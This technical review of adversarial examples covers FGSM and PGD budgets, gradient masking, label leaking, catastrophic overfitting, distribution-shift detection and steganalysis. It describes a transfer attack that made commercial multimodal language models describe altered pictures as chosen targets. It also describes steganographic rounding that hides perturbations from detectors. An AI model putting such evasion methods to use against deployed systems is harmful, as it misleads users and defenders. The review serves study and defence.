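FGSM's error rate can stay nearly flat as the budget grows. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports FGSM attacks on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. Top-1 error (the share of images whose most likely class is wrong) was 63% to 69% for ε from 2 to 32 on the 0–255 scale, so it varied by only about six points across a sixteenfold range of budgets. An iterative attack, which took many small steps towards the class the network rated least likely, produced an error of at least 99% at ε = 16, so FGSM's plateau was not the highest error the classifier could be pushed to.

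The same three researchers extended the sweep to ε = 128 in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). Accuracy under FGSM stayed roughly level up to ε = 32, then fell slowly to almost zero. They attribute the fall to perturbations so large that even people could no longer recognise the images. Errors at those sizes are therefore not evidence that the model is vulnerable to adversarial examples.

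Accuracy under a one-step attack can also rise as the budget ε grows. When Kurakin and colleagues aimed a single step at the least likely class, an ordinarily trained network's accuracy rose from 27.2% at ε = 8 to 29.5% at ε = 16, and a deeper network's rose from 30.0% to 31.6%.

A large FGSM step can overshoot because the gradient is exact only at the starting point. Suppose that changing one pixel by δ leaves the true class's logit ahead by 10|δ − 0.15| − 0.5, a function that ReLU units can compute exactly. The lead is 1.0 at the original image and shrinks at first as the pixel gets brighter, so FGSM brightens the pixel by the full ε. Any ε between 0.1 and 0.2 changes the label. At ε = 0.3, the lead is back to 1.0 and FGSM fails, even though the budget allows the best change, 0.15. PGD measures the slope again after each small step, so it stays near 0.15.

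For a smooth loss, adding the second-order term to the linear approximation gives

$$L(x+\varepsilon s) \approx L(x) + \varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa\,\varepsilon^2, \qquad s = \mathrm{sign}(g),$$

where κ is the rate at which the slope declines along the FGSM direction. Doubling ε doubles the linear gain but quadruples the correction. If κ is positive, the loss peaks at $\varepsilon = \lVert g\rVert_1/\kappa$, and at twice that budget the gain has vanished.

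*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) measures how nearly constant the gradient is within the budget by taking the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within ε of it. The cosine is 1 for a linear loss and close to 0 when the two gradients are almost perpendicular. The measurement takes two backward passes per image, and a low value suggests that FGSM may be unreliable at that ε.

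### Gradient masking

Adversarial training adds new adversarial examples to the training data at every step. Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean images and FGSM examples equal weight in the loss. A maxout network's error rate on FGSM examples made from MNIST digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. With the original network size, the error rate on clean digits also fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports that an adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of the examples generated on the original network, but only 17.9% of those generated on the adversarially trained network itself. This is odd, because an attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one without it. The gap is small, but gradient masking would produce a gap in the same direction.

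In gradient masking, the network misclassifies some images within the budget, but the gradient at the original image doesn't lead to them. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives gradient masking as the reason networks trained on FGSM examples resist white-box attacks better than black-box ones. Wiyatno and colleagues cite a similar finding that the robustness gained from single-step adversarial training was mainly due to masking.

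The ImageNet experiments of Kurakin and colleagues show how much a one-step test can miss. They trained a network on one-step examples aimed at the least likely class, then attacked it with one step and with many. The table gives top-1 accuracy:

| Training | Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | One step | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Adversarial | Iterative | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
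| Ordinary | Iterative | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

The trained network was almost as accurate against the one-step attack as on clean images (77.6%), but it did hardly better than an undefended network against the iterative attack.

More steps don't always expose gradient masking, because every step relies on the same kind of gradient. According to *A New Family of Neural Networks Provably Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2019), defensive distillation protects a network from both FGSM and its iterative version but not from attacks in general. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes a network, trained adversarially on a synthetic two-dimensional dataset, that resisted PGD but was less robust to FGSM, even though PGD is the stronger attack. The network's gradients near the data pointed in the right direction but were tiny. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, so it still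 took a full step.

The main symptom of gradient masking is that attacks that don't use the classifier's gradient succeed more often than attacks that do. Adversarial examples made on another model may fool the classifier more often than examples made with its own gradient, or a random search may find errors where the gradient attack found none. Another sign is an error rate that stays low under PGD even at ε = 0.5, since no classifier can do better than guess at that budget.

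### Label leaking

A network trained on FGSM examples can score higher on them than on clean images. Kurakin and colleagues found this on ImageNet and called it label leaking:

| One-step examples used for training and testing | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, using the true label | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Aimed at the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

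FGSM uses the true label to calculate its gradient, and the resulting pattern is simple enough for a network to learn and use as a hint to the label. A label has leaked if the network classifies an example correctly when the attack used the true label, but misclassifies the corresponding example when the attack did not. The adversarially trained MNIST network from 2014 had the same flaw, but it leaked only 79 labels out of 10,000 at ε = 0.3, too few to notice among the errors the attack caused.

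The usual practice of attacking only correctly classified images hides this symptom, because accuracy can rise above the clean level only if the perturbation corrects images the network had misclassified. In the ImageNet experiment, the rise from 76.6% to 88.7% means FGSM at ε = 8 corrected at least half of the network's original mistakes. A tester who suspects leaking should therefore run FGSM once on all the images, including the misclassified ones.

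Kurakin and colleagues recommend replacing the true label with the network's own prediction, and say that leaking disappears when the attack doesn't use the true label. But *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports leaking even then, and argues that it results naturally from training on one-step examples. The replacement also doesn't change the perturbation on a correctly classified image, because the predicted label is the true label.

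*Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) describes the symptom differently, as higher accuracy at larger perturbations than at smaller ones. That pattern alone isn't enough for a diagnosis, because ordinary overshoot can also produce it, and the least-likely-class row above also rises between ε = 2 and 8. Accuracy above the clean level is the clearer sign. According to the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), training on PGD examples avoids the problem because FGSM produces a more restricted set of examples.

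### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training can also collapse partway through. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named this catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero, while accuracy under FGSM stays high. They trained CIFAR-10 networks for a budget of 8/255 and tested them using PGD with 50 steps and ten random restarts:

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
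|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, training stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

One of the two collapsed networks had the highest clean accuracy, so selecting by clean accuracy alone would have chosen it. Testing with FGSM is even more misleading. In a run by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% as accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average PGD loss had never exceeded the FGSM loss by more than 5%, so the single step had been a good approximation to PGD until it abruptly became useless.

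In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) recorded the collapse within one epoch (a single pass through the training data), as accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5%. Pan saved the network more often and found that most of the fall took about 75 batches, during which clean accuracy rose. A weaker PGD attack, with three steps of 2/255, also failed to reveal the collapse and put accuracy at 86%. Three such steps can't use the whole budget, but that doesn't explain the 86%, because accuracy under the same attack was lower before the collapse. Pan attributes the high figure to gradient masking.

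Pan counts a run as collapsed if accuracy under ten-step PGD drops by more than 30 points in one epoch and stays below 10% for the next three, while FGSM accuracy remains above 30%. The rule is easy to apply to any training log that records accuracy under both attacks. It missed one of Pan's networks, which kept a high PGD accuracy on the validation images but lost its robustness on the test set.

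There is less agreement on the cause. Wong and colleagues suggested that plain FGSM fails because it only changes a pixel by 0 or ±ε, so the network never sees the values in between. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on PGD examples with every change pushed out to ±ε. The network reached 50.64% accuracy under PGD, compared with 50.48% after normal PGD training, so the values in between were not needed. They argue that a random start helps because it makes the perturbation shorter on average, which keeps the linear approximation accurate. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 worked about as well as a random start (45.35% and 45.60%, both with early stopping), and the random start also failed once the budget reached 10/255.

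*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) instead attributes the failure to the narrow range of directions that a single step explores. The ±ε experiment doesn't rule this out, because PGD can reach combinations of signs that FGSM would never produce.

Pan studied the network's weights instead of the attack. Along the straight line from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, while accuracy under PGD lost about 70% of its value or more. Reversing the change would therefore have lowered the training loss little, if at all. The averaged weights stayed robust throughout, so Pan returns to them when PGD accuracy drops by more than eight points, and uses this safeguard with a modified training loss. None of four CIFAR-10 runs with the safeguard collapsed,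 compared with half of the runs without it. Pan acknowledges that four runs without a collapse are statistically compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

### Scores under stronger attacks

FGSM training can produce real robustness when it doesn't collapse, but the scores are far lower than one-step tests suggest. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained the same small network with more than 20 methods, using identical schedules and no extra data. These are some of their averages over three runs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

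| Training method | Clean | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.17% | 42.49% | 37.28% |
| PGD | 85.35% | 46.31% | 44.33% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.36% | 54.17% | 50.49% |
| NuAT (single-step) | 80.98% | 54.63% | 50.10% |
| LIET (single-step) | 80.68% | 55.97% | 49.99% |
| ELLE (single-step) | 77.78% | 47.19% | 32.46% |

Plain FGSM training scores above zero here because the benchmark keeps the version of each network that did best under PGD on validation images, and that version can predate a collapse. Even PGD with 50 steps overstates robustness by about two to six points for most of these methods and reverses the order of NuAT and LIET.

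The problem is worse with ELLE, whose AutoAttack scores have a standard deviation of 25 points. That spread would fit two runs at about 47% and one collapsed network at about 3%. If two runs also scored alike under 50-step PGD, the collapsed network would have scored about 37% on that attack.

Pan reports the best AutoAttack scores so far for fast training on these benchmarks: 50.45% on CIFAR-10, 27.15% on CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and 20.47% on Tiny-ImageNet. A small network trained this way still gets about half of the CIFAR-10 images wrong at 8/255.

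Scores on the RobustBench leaderboard aren't directly comparable with these. Pan and Yao note that its top entries use very different architectures and training schedules, and that leading models increasingly train on hundreds of millions of generated images. A higher position may therefore reflect a larger network or more data rather than a better defence. A fair comparison requires an entry with a similar network and training set, tested with the same version of AutoAttack at the same ε.

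### Examples generated on one model and used on another

A larger budget helps more when the attacker doesn't have the target model. Kurakin and colleagues generated examples on one ImageNet network and tried them on others. Raising ε from 8 to 16 increased the number that fooled the source network by less than 1%, but the number that also fooled the target rose by more than 20%. The white-box error rate can therefore level off while a larger budget still makes the examples more likely to fool other models.

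They also found that, among examples that fooled the source model, those made with FGSM transferred best. At ε = 16, 56% of them also fooled a separately trained copy, compared with 46% for an iterative version of FGSM. These rates exclude examples that failed to fool the source, and FGSM produced more of those. Counting every image, the copy's error was 52% for FGSM and 51% for the iterative attack.

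In a recent malware study, *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026) found a larger advantage for FGSM over PGD. They trained a neural network to imitate a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees), attacked the network, and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the forest. FGSM's highest success rate was 52.89%, at ε = 0.15, and PGD's was 45.19%, at ε = 0.20. They conclude that PGD adapts too closely to the imitating network. Their success rates include samples that the forest misclassified even without an attack, about 12% of the total.

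Part of the gap arises because PGD's perturbations were 21% shorter in L2 on average. At ε = 0.10, FGSM succeeded on 45.4% and PGD on 36.2%. But PGD's perturbations at that budget were about as long as FGSM's at 0.075, where FGSM succeeded on 38.9%, so most of the lead disappears when the lengths match. At the largest budget, FGSM still led by almost eight points when lengths were similar, with PGD at 0.20 and FGSM at 0.15. The study covers only one pair of models. It also altered standardised measurements of each file without producing working malware, so the rates are an upper estimate of what a real attacker could achieve with these methods.

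For commercial models that accept images, the budget made an even greater difference. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, tried to make three such models describe an altered picture as if it were a different, chosen one. They used a 300-step attack developed on other models, so these figures don't describe FGSM. The average success rates over 100 pairs of pictures were:

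| ε | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 4.0% | 28.3% | 60.0% | 80.0% |

The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Yuan and colleagues describe 32/255 as far above what people would normally overlook, so the perturbation that gives the highest rate is visible.

The rates also depend on the definition of success. Another language model scored how similar the description of the altered picture was to that of the chosen picture, and a score above 0.5 counted as success. In a larger test at 16/255, lowering the threshold to 0.3 raised the rate for GPT-5.4 from 44.5% to 75.4%. Reports of a curve like this should therefore state the success criterion as well as the budget.

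### What an FGSM or JSMA result can support

A successful attack proves that the classifier makes an error within the budget, but an attack can fail even when such an error exists. Accuracy under FGSM is therefore an upper limit on the classifier's worst-case accuracy at that ε, and a better attack can only lower the limit. If FGSM at 8/255 changes the label of 40% of correctly classified images, it doesn't follow that the classifier is robust on the other 60% at that budget.

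Likewise, a JSMA success at 4% distortion proves that changing a few pixels is enough for that image and target class, but a failure at 14.5% doesn't rule out that a different set of pixels would work. Neither result shows how the classifier handles small changes to every pixel.

If FGSM and JSMA mostly fail, the next step is to run PGD with many steps and restarts, run AutoAttack, and test examples transferred from another model. An image should count as misclassified if any of these attacks succeeds within the budget.

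Establishing robustness requires a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the label. Wong and colleagues obtained such proofs for a small MNIST network trained with FGSM from random starts. At ε = 0.1, the network's accuracy under PGD was 97.53%, but exact verification showed that its true accuracy was 96.8%, so PGD had missed errors on about 0.7% of the images. At ε = 0.3, exact verification would have taken too long even for a network that small.

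## Why distance from benign data grows with the budget

A larger budget usually fools the classifier more often, but it also lets the altered inputs move further from benign data. A defender can look for that shift without knowing any correct labels. Measuring it requires a distance between two distributions, such as those of benign digits and the digits FGSM produces at a fixed ε, rather than between an image and its altered copy.

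### Two distances between distributions

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) relies on a kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel:

$$K(x,y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

It equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width σ. Let x and x′ be independent draws from the benign distribution, and y and y′ independent draws from the altered one. Then

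$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = E[K(x,x')] + E[K(y,y')] - 2E[K(x,y)],$$

where E stands for the average. The formula adds the average similarity between two benign inputs to the average similarity between two altered inputs, then subtracts twice the average similarity between a benign input and an altered one. If the two distributions are the same, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. With a Gaussian kernel, it is zero only in that case. It can't exceed √2, about 1.41, because every similarity lies between 0 and 1.

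Energy distance follows the same pattern but uses Euclidean distances instead of similarities, so there is no width to choose:

$$\mathrm{ED} = 2E\lVert x-y\rVert_2 - E\lVert x-x'\rVert_2 - E\lVert y-y'\rVert_2.$$

Grosse and colleagues describe it as MMD without a kernel. More exactly, it is the squared MMD for the kernel −‖x − y‖.

If a single feature is 0 in half of all benign inputs and 1 in the other half, adding 0.1 to every value gives an energy distance of 0.1 and, with σ = 1, an MMD of 0.07. Swapping the 0s and 1s changes each input ten times as much, but both distances are zero because the distribution doesn't change.

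### The upper limit

MMD ignores which altered input came from which original, but pairing them up gives a simple upper limit. A Gaussian kernel corresponds to a map φ that turns each input into a vector, with K(x, y) equal to the dot product of φ(x) and φ(y). The MMD is the distance between the average vectors of the two distributions. If each altered input is x + η, the distance between the averages can't exceed the average distance within the pairs:

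$$\mathrm{MMD} = \big\lVert E[\varphi(x+\eta)-\varphi(x)]\big\rVert \le E\,\lVert \varphi(x+\eta)-\varphi(x)\rVert.$$

The kernel formula gives the distance within a pair:

$$\lVert \varphi(x+\eta)-\varphi(x)\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert\eta\rVert_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) \le \frac{\lVert\eta\rVert_2^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

The last step uses the fact that 1 − e⁻ᵗ is never more than t. The MMD is therefore at most the average L2 length of the perturbation divided by σ. With the L2 limits for the two methods (taking θ as positive and assuming that JSMA changes each of its k features once), this becomes:

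$$\mathrm{MMD}_{\mathrm{FGSM}} \le \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathrm{MMD}_{\mathrm{JSMA}} \le \frac{\theta\sqrt{k}}{\sigma}.$$

If k varies between images, the second limit uses the average of √k. For energy distance, the triangle inequality gives a limit of twice the average L2 length.

The table below uses σ = 10, which is close to the typical distance between two MNIST digits.

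| Perturbation on MNIST | L2 length, at most | MMD, at most |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.07 | 1.96 | 0.20 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.275 | 7.70 | 0.77 |
| JSMA, 20 pixels, θ = 1 | 4.47 | 0.45 |

A small budget guarantees a small MMD in pixel space, but a large budget only allows a large MMD and does not guarantee one, as the swapped 0s and 1s show. The MMD can also stay small because changes to different images cancel out. When σ is large compared with the distances between inputs, the MMD is approximately the L2 distance between the average benign input and the average altered input, divided by σ, so it mainly reflects changes that many images share. Zhou and colleagues found the same limitation when they used the features a network computes just before its output. Adversarial examples had a clearly larger variance than clean images, but the MMD values for adversarial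 and clean batches overlapped substantially.

The upper limit on MMD depends on how far the attack moves the kernel's inputs. If the defender computes MMD on a network's internal features, a small ε doesn't guarantee a small MMD, because a small change in the pixels can move those features a long way.

### Measured distances on MNIST

Grosse and colleagues measured both distances on MNIST for several attacks and a few harmless alterations. They averaged over randomly drawn sets of 1,000 images, so a digit and its altered copy rarely appeared in the same comparison. The baseline is the distance between unaltered training images and unaltered test images.

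| Alteration | MMD | Energy distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.105 | 130.85 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.07 | 0.281 | 157.90 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.275 | 0.603 | 213.97 |
| JSMA, about 20 pixels | 0.140 | 137.63 |
| Attack on a decision tree, about 1 pixel | 0.100 | 130.71 |
| Attack on a linear classifier, ε = 0.25 | 0.524 | 186.32 |
| Mirror image | 0.306 | 135.00 |
| Subsampling | 2.159 | 102.70 |
| Gaussian blur | 1.021 | 128.52 |

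MMD and energy distance both grow with FGSM's ε. Raising ε by a factor of 3.9 roughly tripled each distance's increase over the baseline. Data altered by the one-pixel attack on a decision tree is indistinguishable from unaltered data. These results fit the upper limit, but two values of ε on one dataset are weak evidence about the shape of the curve.

The numbers are comparable only within the table. An MMD of 2.159 is impossible for a kernel whose values never exceed 1, even if the column holds squared values, which can't exceed 2. The energy distances also seem to be on a different scale, since the true value for two samples of unaltered digits should be close to zero, not 130.85. The accompanying text describes blur as significantly increasing only the energy distance, but in the table blur raises the MMD tenfold and slightly lowers the energy distance.

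Blurred and subsampled digits have a higher MMD than any of the attacked ones, so a large distance alone doesn't indicate an attack.

### Why JSMA scores below a weak FGSM

JSMA's MMD is half that of FGSM at ε = 0.07, although JSMA's perturbation may well be longer. A perturbation that turns 20 black pixels white has an L2 length of 4.5. FGSM's perturbation at 0.07 has a length of at most 1.96, or about 1.5 if clipping cancels as many of the changes as it did in the MNIST tests by Ismalej and colleagues. Grosse and colleagues attribute JSMA's subtler effect to the small number of features it modifies. But a Gaussian kernel depends on the L2 length of a perturbation, however many features it changes, so the small number of features can't be the whole reason.

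A better explanation may be that FGSM alters every digit in a similar way and JSMA doesn't, though this is inferred rather than measured. FGSM brightens about half of each image's black pixels and clipping leaves the rest black, so every digit gets a greyer background. JSMA picks different pixels in different images, so its changes mostly average out across images.

Rough arithmetic supports part of this. If four fifths of each image is black and half of those pixels rise by 0.07, the average black pixel rises by 0.035 and the average image moves by about 0.9 in L2. If JSMA whitens 20 pixels per image and spreads its choices evenly over all 784 positions, the average image moves by about 0.7. Averaging shrinks JSMA's perturbation by a factor of six and FGSM's by a factor of less than two, so JSMA's is no longer the larger. This doesn't explain why JSMA's distance from benign data is so much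 smaller than FGSM's, particularly since JSMA probably favours pixels near the strokes, which would move the average image further. Perhaps many of JSMA's changes were smaller than the full range from black to white.

The grey background matters most at the edge of the image. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined a detector based on principal component analysis, which replaces the pixels with combinations of pixels, ordered by how much the training images vary along each. The detector identified adversarial digits because they had much larger values than benign ones on the last combinations. The last 74 of the 784 combinations account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training set. They consist almost entirely of border pixels, which are nearly always black because the digits sit in the middle of a larger frame, but the attack had made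 those pixels slightly positive.

The same comparison showed no detectable difference on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no such border. Carlini and Wagner conclude that the difference on MNIST is an artefact of the dataset rather than a property of adversarial examples. An attacker can also avoid this difference by leaving the border unchanged. For FGSM, that means multiplying the sign pattern by a mask that is 0 on the border and 1 elsewhere, which removes the grey border from the altered digits without changing the budget ε.

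Masking the border also tests the explanation for the table. If it sharply reduces FGSM's MMD, most of the measured distance came from pixels that contain no part of the digit. Anyone reporting distances on MNIST should compute them with and without the border.

### Does a misclassified input have to be unusual?

Grosse and colleagues also give a general argument that adversarial examples must differ from the training data. A classifier learns an approximation of the true distribution of each class. An altered 4 is still a 4, so it is consistent with the true distribution of 4s. But it can't follow the distribution the classifier has learned, because the classifier would then label it correctly. They conclude that a statistical test with enough inputs can tell adversarial examples from training data.

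A misclassified input can still belong to the benign distribution. The LeNet-based network that Papernot and colleagues attacked misclassified about 1% of its own training images, even though nobody had altered them.

The argument works better for error rates than for single inputs. If a classifier mislabels 1% of benign inputs and 90% of altered ones, the two distributions must differ, because inputs that this classifier gets wrong are much more common among the altered ones. However, a collection of ordinary test errors differs from benign data in the same way. A defender also can't measure the difference directly without the true labels.

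Two distributions can also differ completely in this sense and still be very close in MMD. On CIFAR-10, an ε of 1/255 limits the perturbation's L2 norm to at most 0.22. With σ = 10, the MMD is then at most 0.022, even if the classifier mislabels every altered image. Given enough inputs, a test that can detect any difference will detect this one, but this argument doesn't establish how many it would need.

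Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, argue instead that a perfect adversarial example would, in principle, have the same distribution as natural images of some class. They build on a comparison with steganography, the hiding of messages in images, from *Detecting Adversarial Examples* (Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues, 2018). In steganography, the hiding method determines the distribution of the images that carry messages, but nothing in the definition of an adversarial example rules out a match with natural images. Measurements are therefore needed to tell how close real attacks come to this.

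### Leaving the data manifold

Real images occupy a thin region of the input space. Researchers usually picture this region as a curved surface, called the data manifold, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. A common view is that adversarial examples lie off the manifold.

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) tested this on a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. They generated letters from 1,000 fonts and shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them, so every possible image came from a known formula. After attacking a classifier with PGD at ε = 0.3, they searched for the closest image that the formula could produce, which was almost always the original. The distance from the manifold was therefore about equal to the L2 length of the perturbation, so the perturbation was nearly perpendicular to the manifold.

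They found the same on EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters, approximating the manifold around each image from its 50 nearest neighbours. If FGSM behaves similarly, the distance of its adversarial examples from the manifold is close to ε√n before clipping and grows in proportion to ε.

The right angle is not very surprising, because a random perturbation is also nearly perpendicular to a manifold that has far fewer dimensions than the image has pixels. If the manifold has m dimensions near an image with n pixels, on average only a fraction m/n of a random perturbation's squared length lies along the manifold. With 784 pixels and the six ways in which Stutz and colleagues transform their letters, the component perpendicular to the manifold has 99.6% of the length of a typical random perturbation. With 50 dimensions, the figure is still 97%. An attack must be designed to stay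 near the manifold, and FGSM's formula has no term for this.

Some attacks do aim for the data manifold. For each class, Stutz and colleagues trained a generative model that turns a short code into an image, then perturbed the code instead of the pixels. The resulting changes looked like natural variations, such as an 8 without its tail or a pullover without its collar. These examples were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples and usually changed the pixels more, but on EMNIST they were closer to the manifold.

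Stutz and colleagues argue that adversarial examples on the manifold are ordinary errors found by deliberate search. When they trained on more images, the test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack fell together, while that of the ordinary pixel attack hardly changed. The evidence is weaker for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, because the generative models were less accurate there. But adversarial examples on the manifold do exist, which is another problem for the argument that misclassified inputs must come from a different distribution.

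### Probability under a model of the images

In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) trained PixelCNN, a network that predicts each pixel from the ones before it, on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Multiplying its predictions for all the pixels gives a probability for the whole image. At ε = 8/255, adversarial examples were typically several orders of magnitude less probable than real images, though PixelCNN had no information about the attacks or the classifier. Attacks that make larger perturbations, including FGSM, were the easiest to detect.

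Random noise also made the images less probable, but it had a much smaller effect on accuracy. These are the results for an undefended network that was 92% accurate on clean images:

| ε | Accuracy with random noise | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92% | 33% |
| 8/255 | 87% | 15% |
| 16/255 | 76% | 11% |

The comparison slightly favours FGSM, because the noise takes any whole-number value up to ε, so its L2 length at 8/255 is only about 60% of FGSM's. But noise at 16/255 is longer than FGSM's perturbation at 8/255, and the network still classified 76% of the noisy images correctly, compared with 15% of the FGSM images, so leaving the benign distribution is not enough to fool a classifier.

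The same experiments also show that changing an image more can bring it closer to benign data. PixelDefend purifies an image by moving each pixel value by up to 16/255 to make the image more probable under PixelCNN. Purified adversarial examples were much harder to tell from real images, even though they could be further from the originals than before purification. Purification didn't always remove the attack's effect, and the network still misclassified 54% of the images after FGSM at 8/255 and purification.

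Song and colleagues proposed purification as a defence and doubted that anyone could attack the whole system at once. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) did so, cutting a defended classifier's accuracy from 95% to 9% at ε = 0.031. This drop in accuracy doesn't indicate how probable the attacked images were.

Whether an adversarial example counts as improbable also depends on the features used to estimate probability. Carlini and Wagner estimated density on CIFAR-10 from the classifier's last hidden layer instead of the pixels. By that estimate, 80% of their adversarial examples were more typical than the images they came from.

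### Small perturbations that stand out

The upper limit on MMD does not guarantee that a small perturbation will evade every detector. MMD with a wide Gaussian kernel treats all directions alike, but a specialised test can be restricted to directions in which benign data barely vary.

In the simplest case, an adversarial image differs from benign data because it contains values that no image file can store. If an attacker adds ε = 0.001 to an 8-bit image and passes the result to the classifier without rounding, each changed value lies about a quarter of the way from one storable level to the next, where benign values never fall. A detector can check for such values as easily as for impossible values in binary features. A tester should therefore round the altered images to 8 bits before measuring any distance, because otherwise the detector may only be recognising unrounded values.

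Rounded images can still have unusual relationships between neighbouring pixels. In a smooth patch of sky, adjacent pixels are often equal. If FGSM moves each of them up or down by two 8-bit steps, with independent signs, half of these equal pairs end up four steps apart. Each change is tiny, but the pattern is rare in photographs and repeats across the whole image. A perturbation's high frequency can matter more than its size. *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (Corbino, 2026) reports a test on one photograph in which FGSM at 16/255 raised an edge-based measure at least fourfold, while a smooth perturbation with the same maximum change left it within 1% of its original value.

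Steganalysis, the detection of hidden messages in images, has relied on such patterns for years. Goodfellow and colleagues had already described adversarial examples as a kind of "accidental steganography". Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View*, applied two standard steganalysis methods to ImageNet. SPAM records how the difference between two neighbouring pixels predicts the next differences in the same direction, which gives 686 statistics per image. SRM does something similar with many more filters and produces 34,671. A simple classifier then learns to separate altered images from unaltered ones. These are the shares of FGSM images that each method caught, with ε on the 0–255 scale:

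| Method | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 6 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAM | 94.3% | 95.6% | 96.3% | 97.1% |
| SRM | 97.9% | 98.2% | 98.6% | 99.0% |
| Detector using the classifier's activations | 82.6% | 89.4% | 92.4% | 95.4% |

Detection still improves with the budget, but for the steganalysis methods the gain from quadrupling ε is less than three percentage points. SPAM wrongly flagged 5.1% of unaltered images at ε = 2 and 2.9% at ε = 8. The detectors were trained on examples from the same attack, which is the best case for a defender. Liu and colleagues say their method works less well on MNIST and CIFAR-10 because small images don't provide enough pixel pairs. However, Schöttle and colleagues reliably detected PGD examples on MNIST at several attack settings, using a method inspired by steganalysis.

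Bonnet and colleagues tested even smaller perturbations using SRNet, a neural network designed for steganalysis. They trained it on ImageNet images that FGSM had altered just enough to fool a classifier. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it detected 93.5% of the FGSM images and 93.3% of images from a version of PGD that limits L2, although the PGD perturbations were less than a third as long. The PGD perturbations had an average L2 length of 84 in 8-bit steps, equivalent to changing about 7,000 of an image's 150,528 colour values by one step each.

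They then took the attacker's side and used steganography to hide the perturbation. When PGD's output is converted to whole numbers, each value can be rounded up or down. Their method chooses the roundings that are hardest to detect, as long as the image still fools the classifier. Two of the three versions, HILL and MiPod, put the larger changes in textured areas, where neighbouring pixels already differ a lot. The third, GINA, also coordinates the changes across nearby pixels and across the three colour channels.

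| PGD images after | Average L2, in 8-bit steps | Caught by SRNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rounding method | 84 | 93.3% |
| HILL | 93 | 86.1% |
| MiPod | 100 | 84.0% |
| GINA | 168 | 44.2% |
| GINA, with more choices per value | 232 | 20.7% |

The longest perturbation, nearly three times the length of the original, was the hardest to detect. The chance of fooling both the classifier and the detector, SRNet, rose from 5.9% to 69.9%. However, SRNet had not been trained on GINA's output, and Bonnet and colleagues left retraining it to future work. A defender who expects this method might therefore catch more of these images.

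## Testing a batch of inputs for a shift away from benign data

Two samples of inputs differ even when they come from the same source. A two-sample test checks whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. It works without knowledge of the attack, but its result applies to the whole batch and doesn't show which inputs were altered.

### The procedure

The steps below follow the version that Zhou and colleagues use.

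1. Collect a reference set of n clean inputs that represent what the classifier normally receives.
2. Collect a query batch of m incoming inputs.
3. Choose a statistic, meaning a number that tends to grow with the difference between two sets, and compute it for the reference set and the batch. MMD and energy distance both qualify.
4. Pool all n + m inputs, shuffle them, deal them into new sets of n and m, and compute the statistic again. Repeat this R times.
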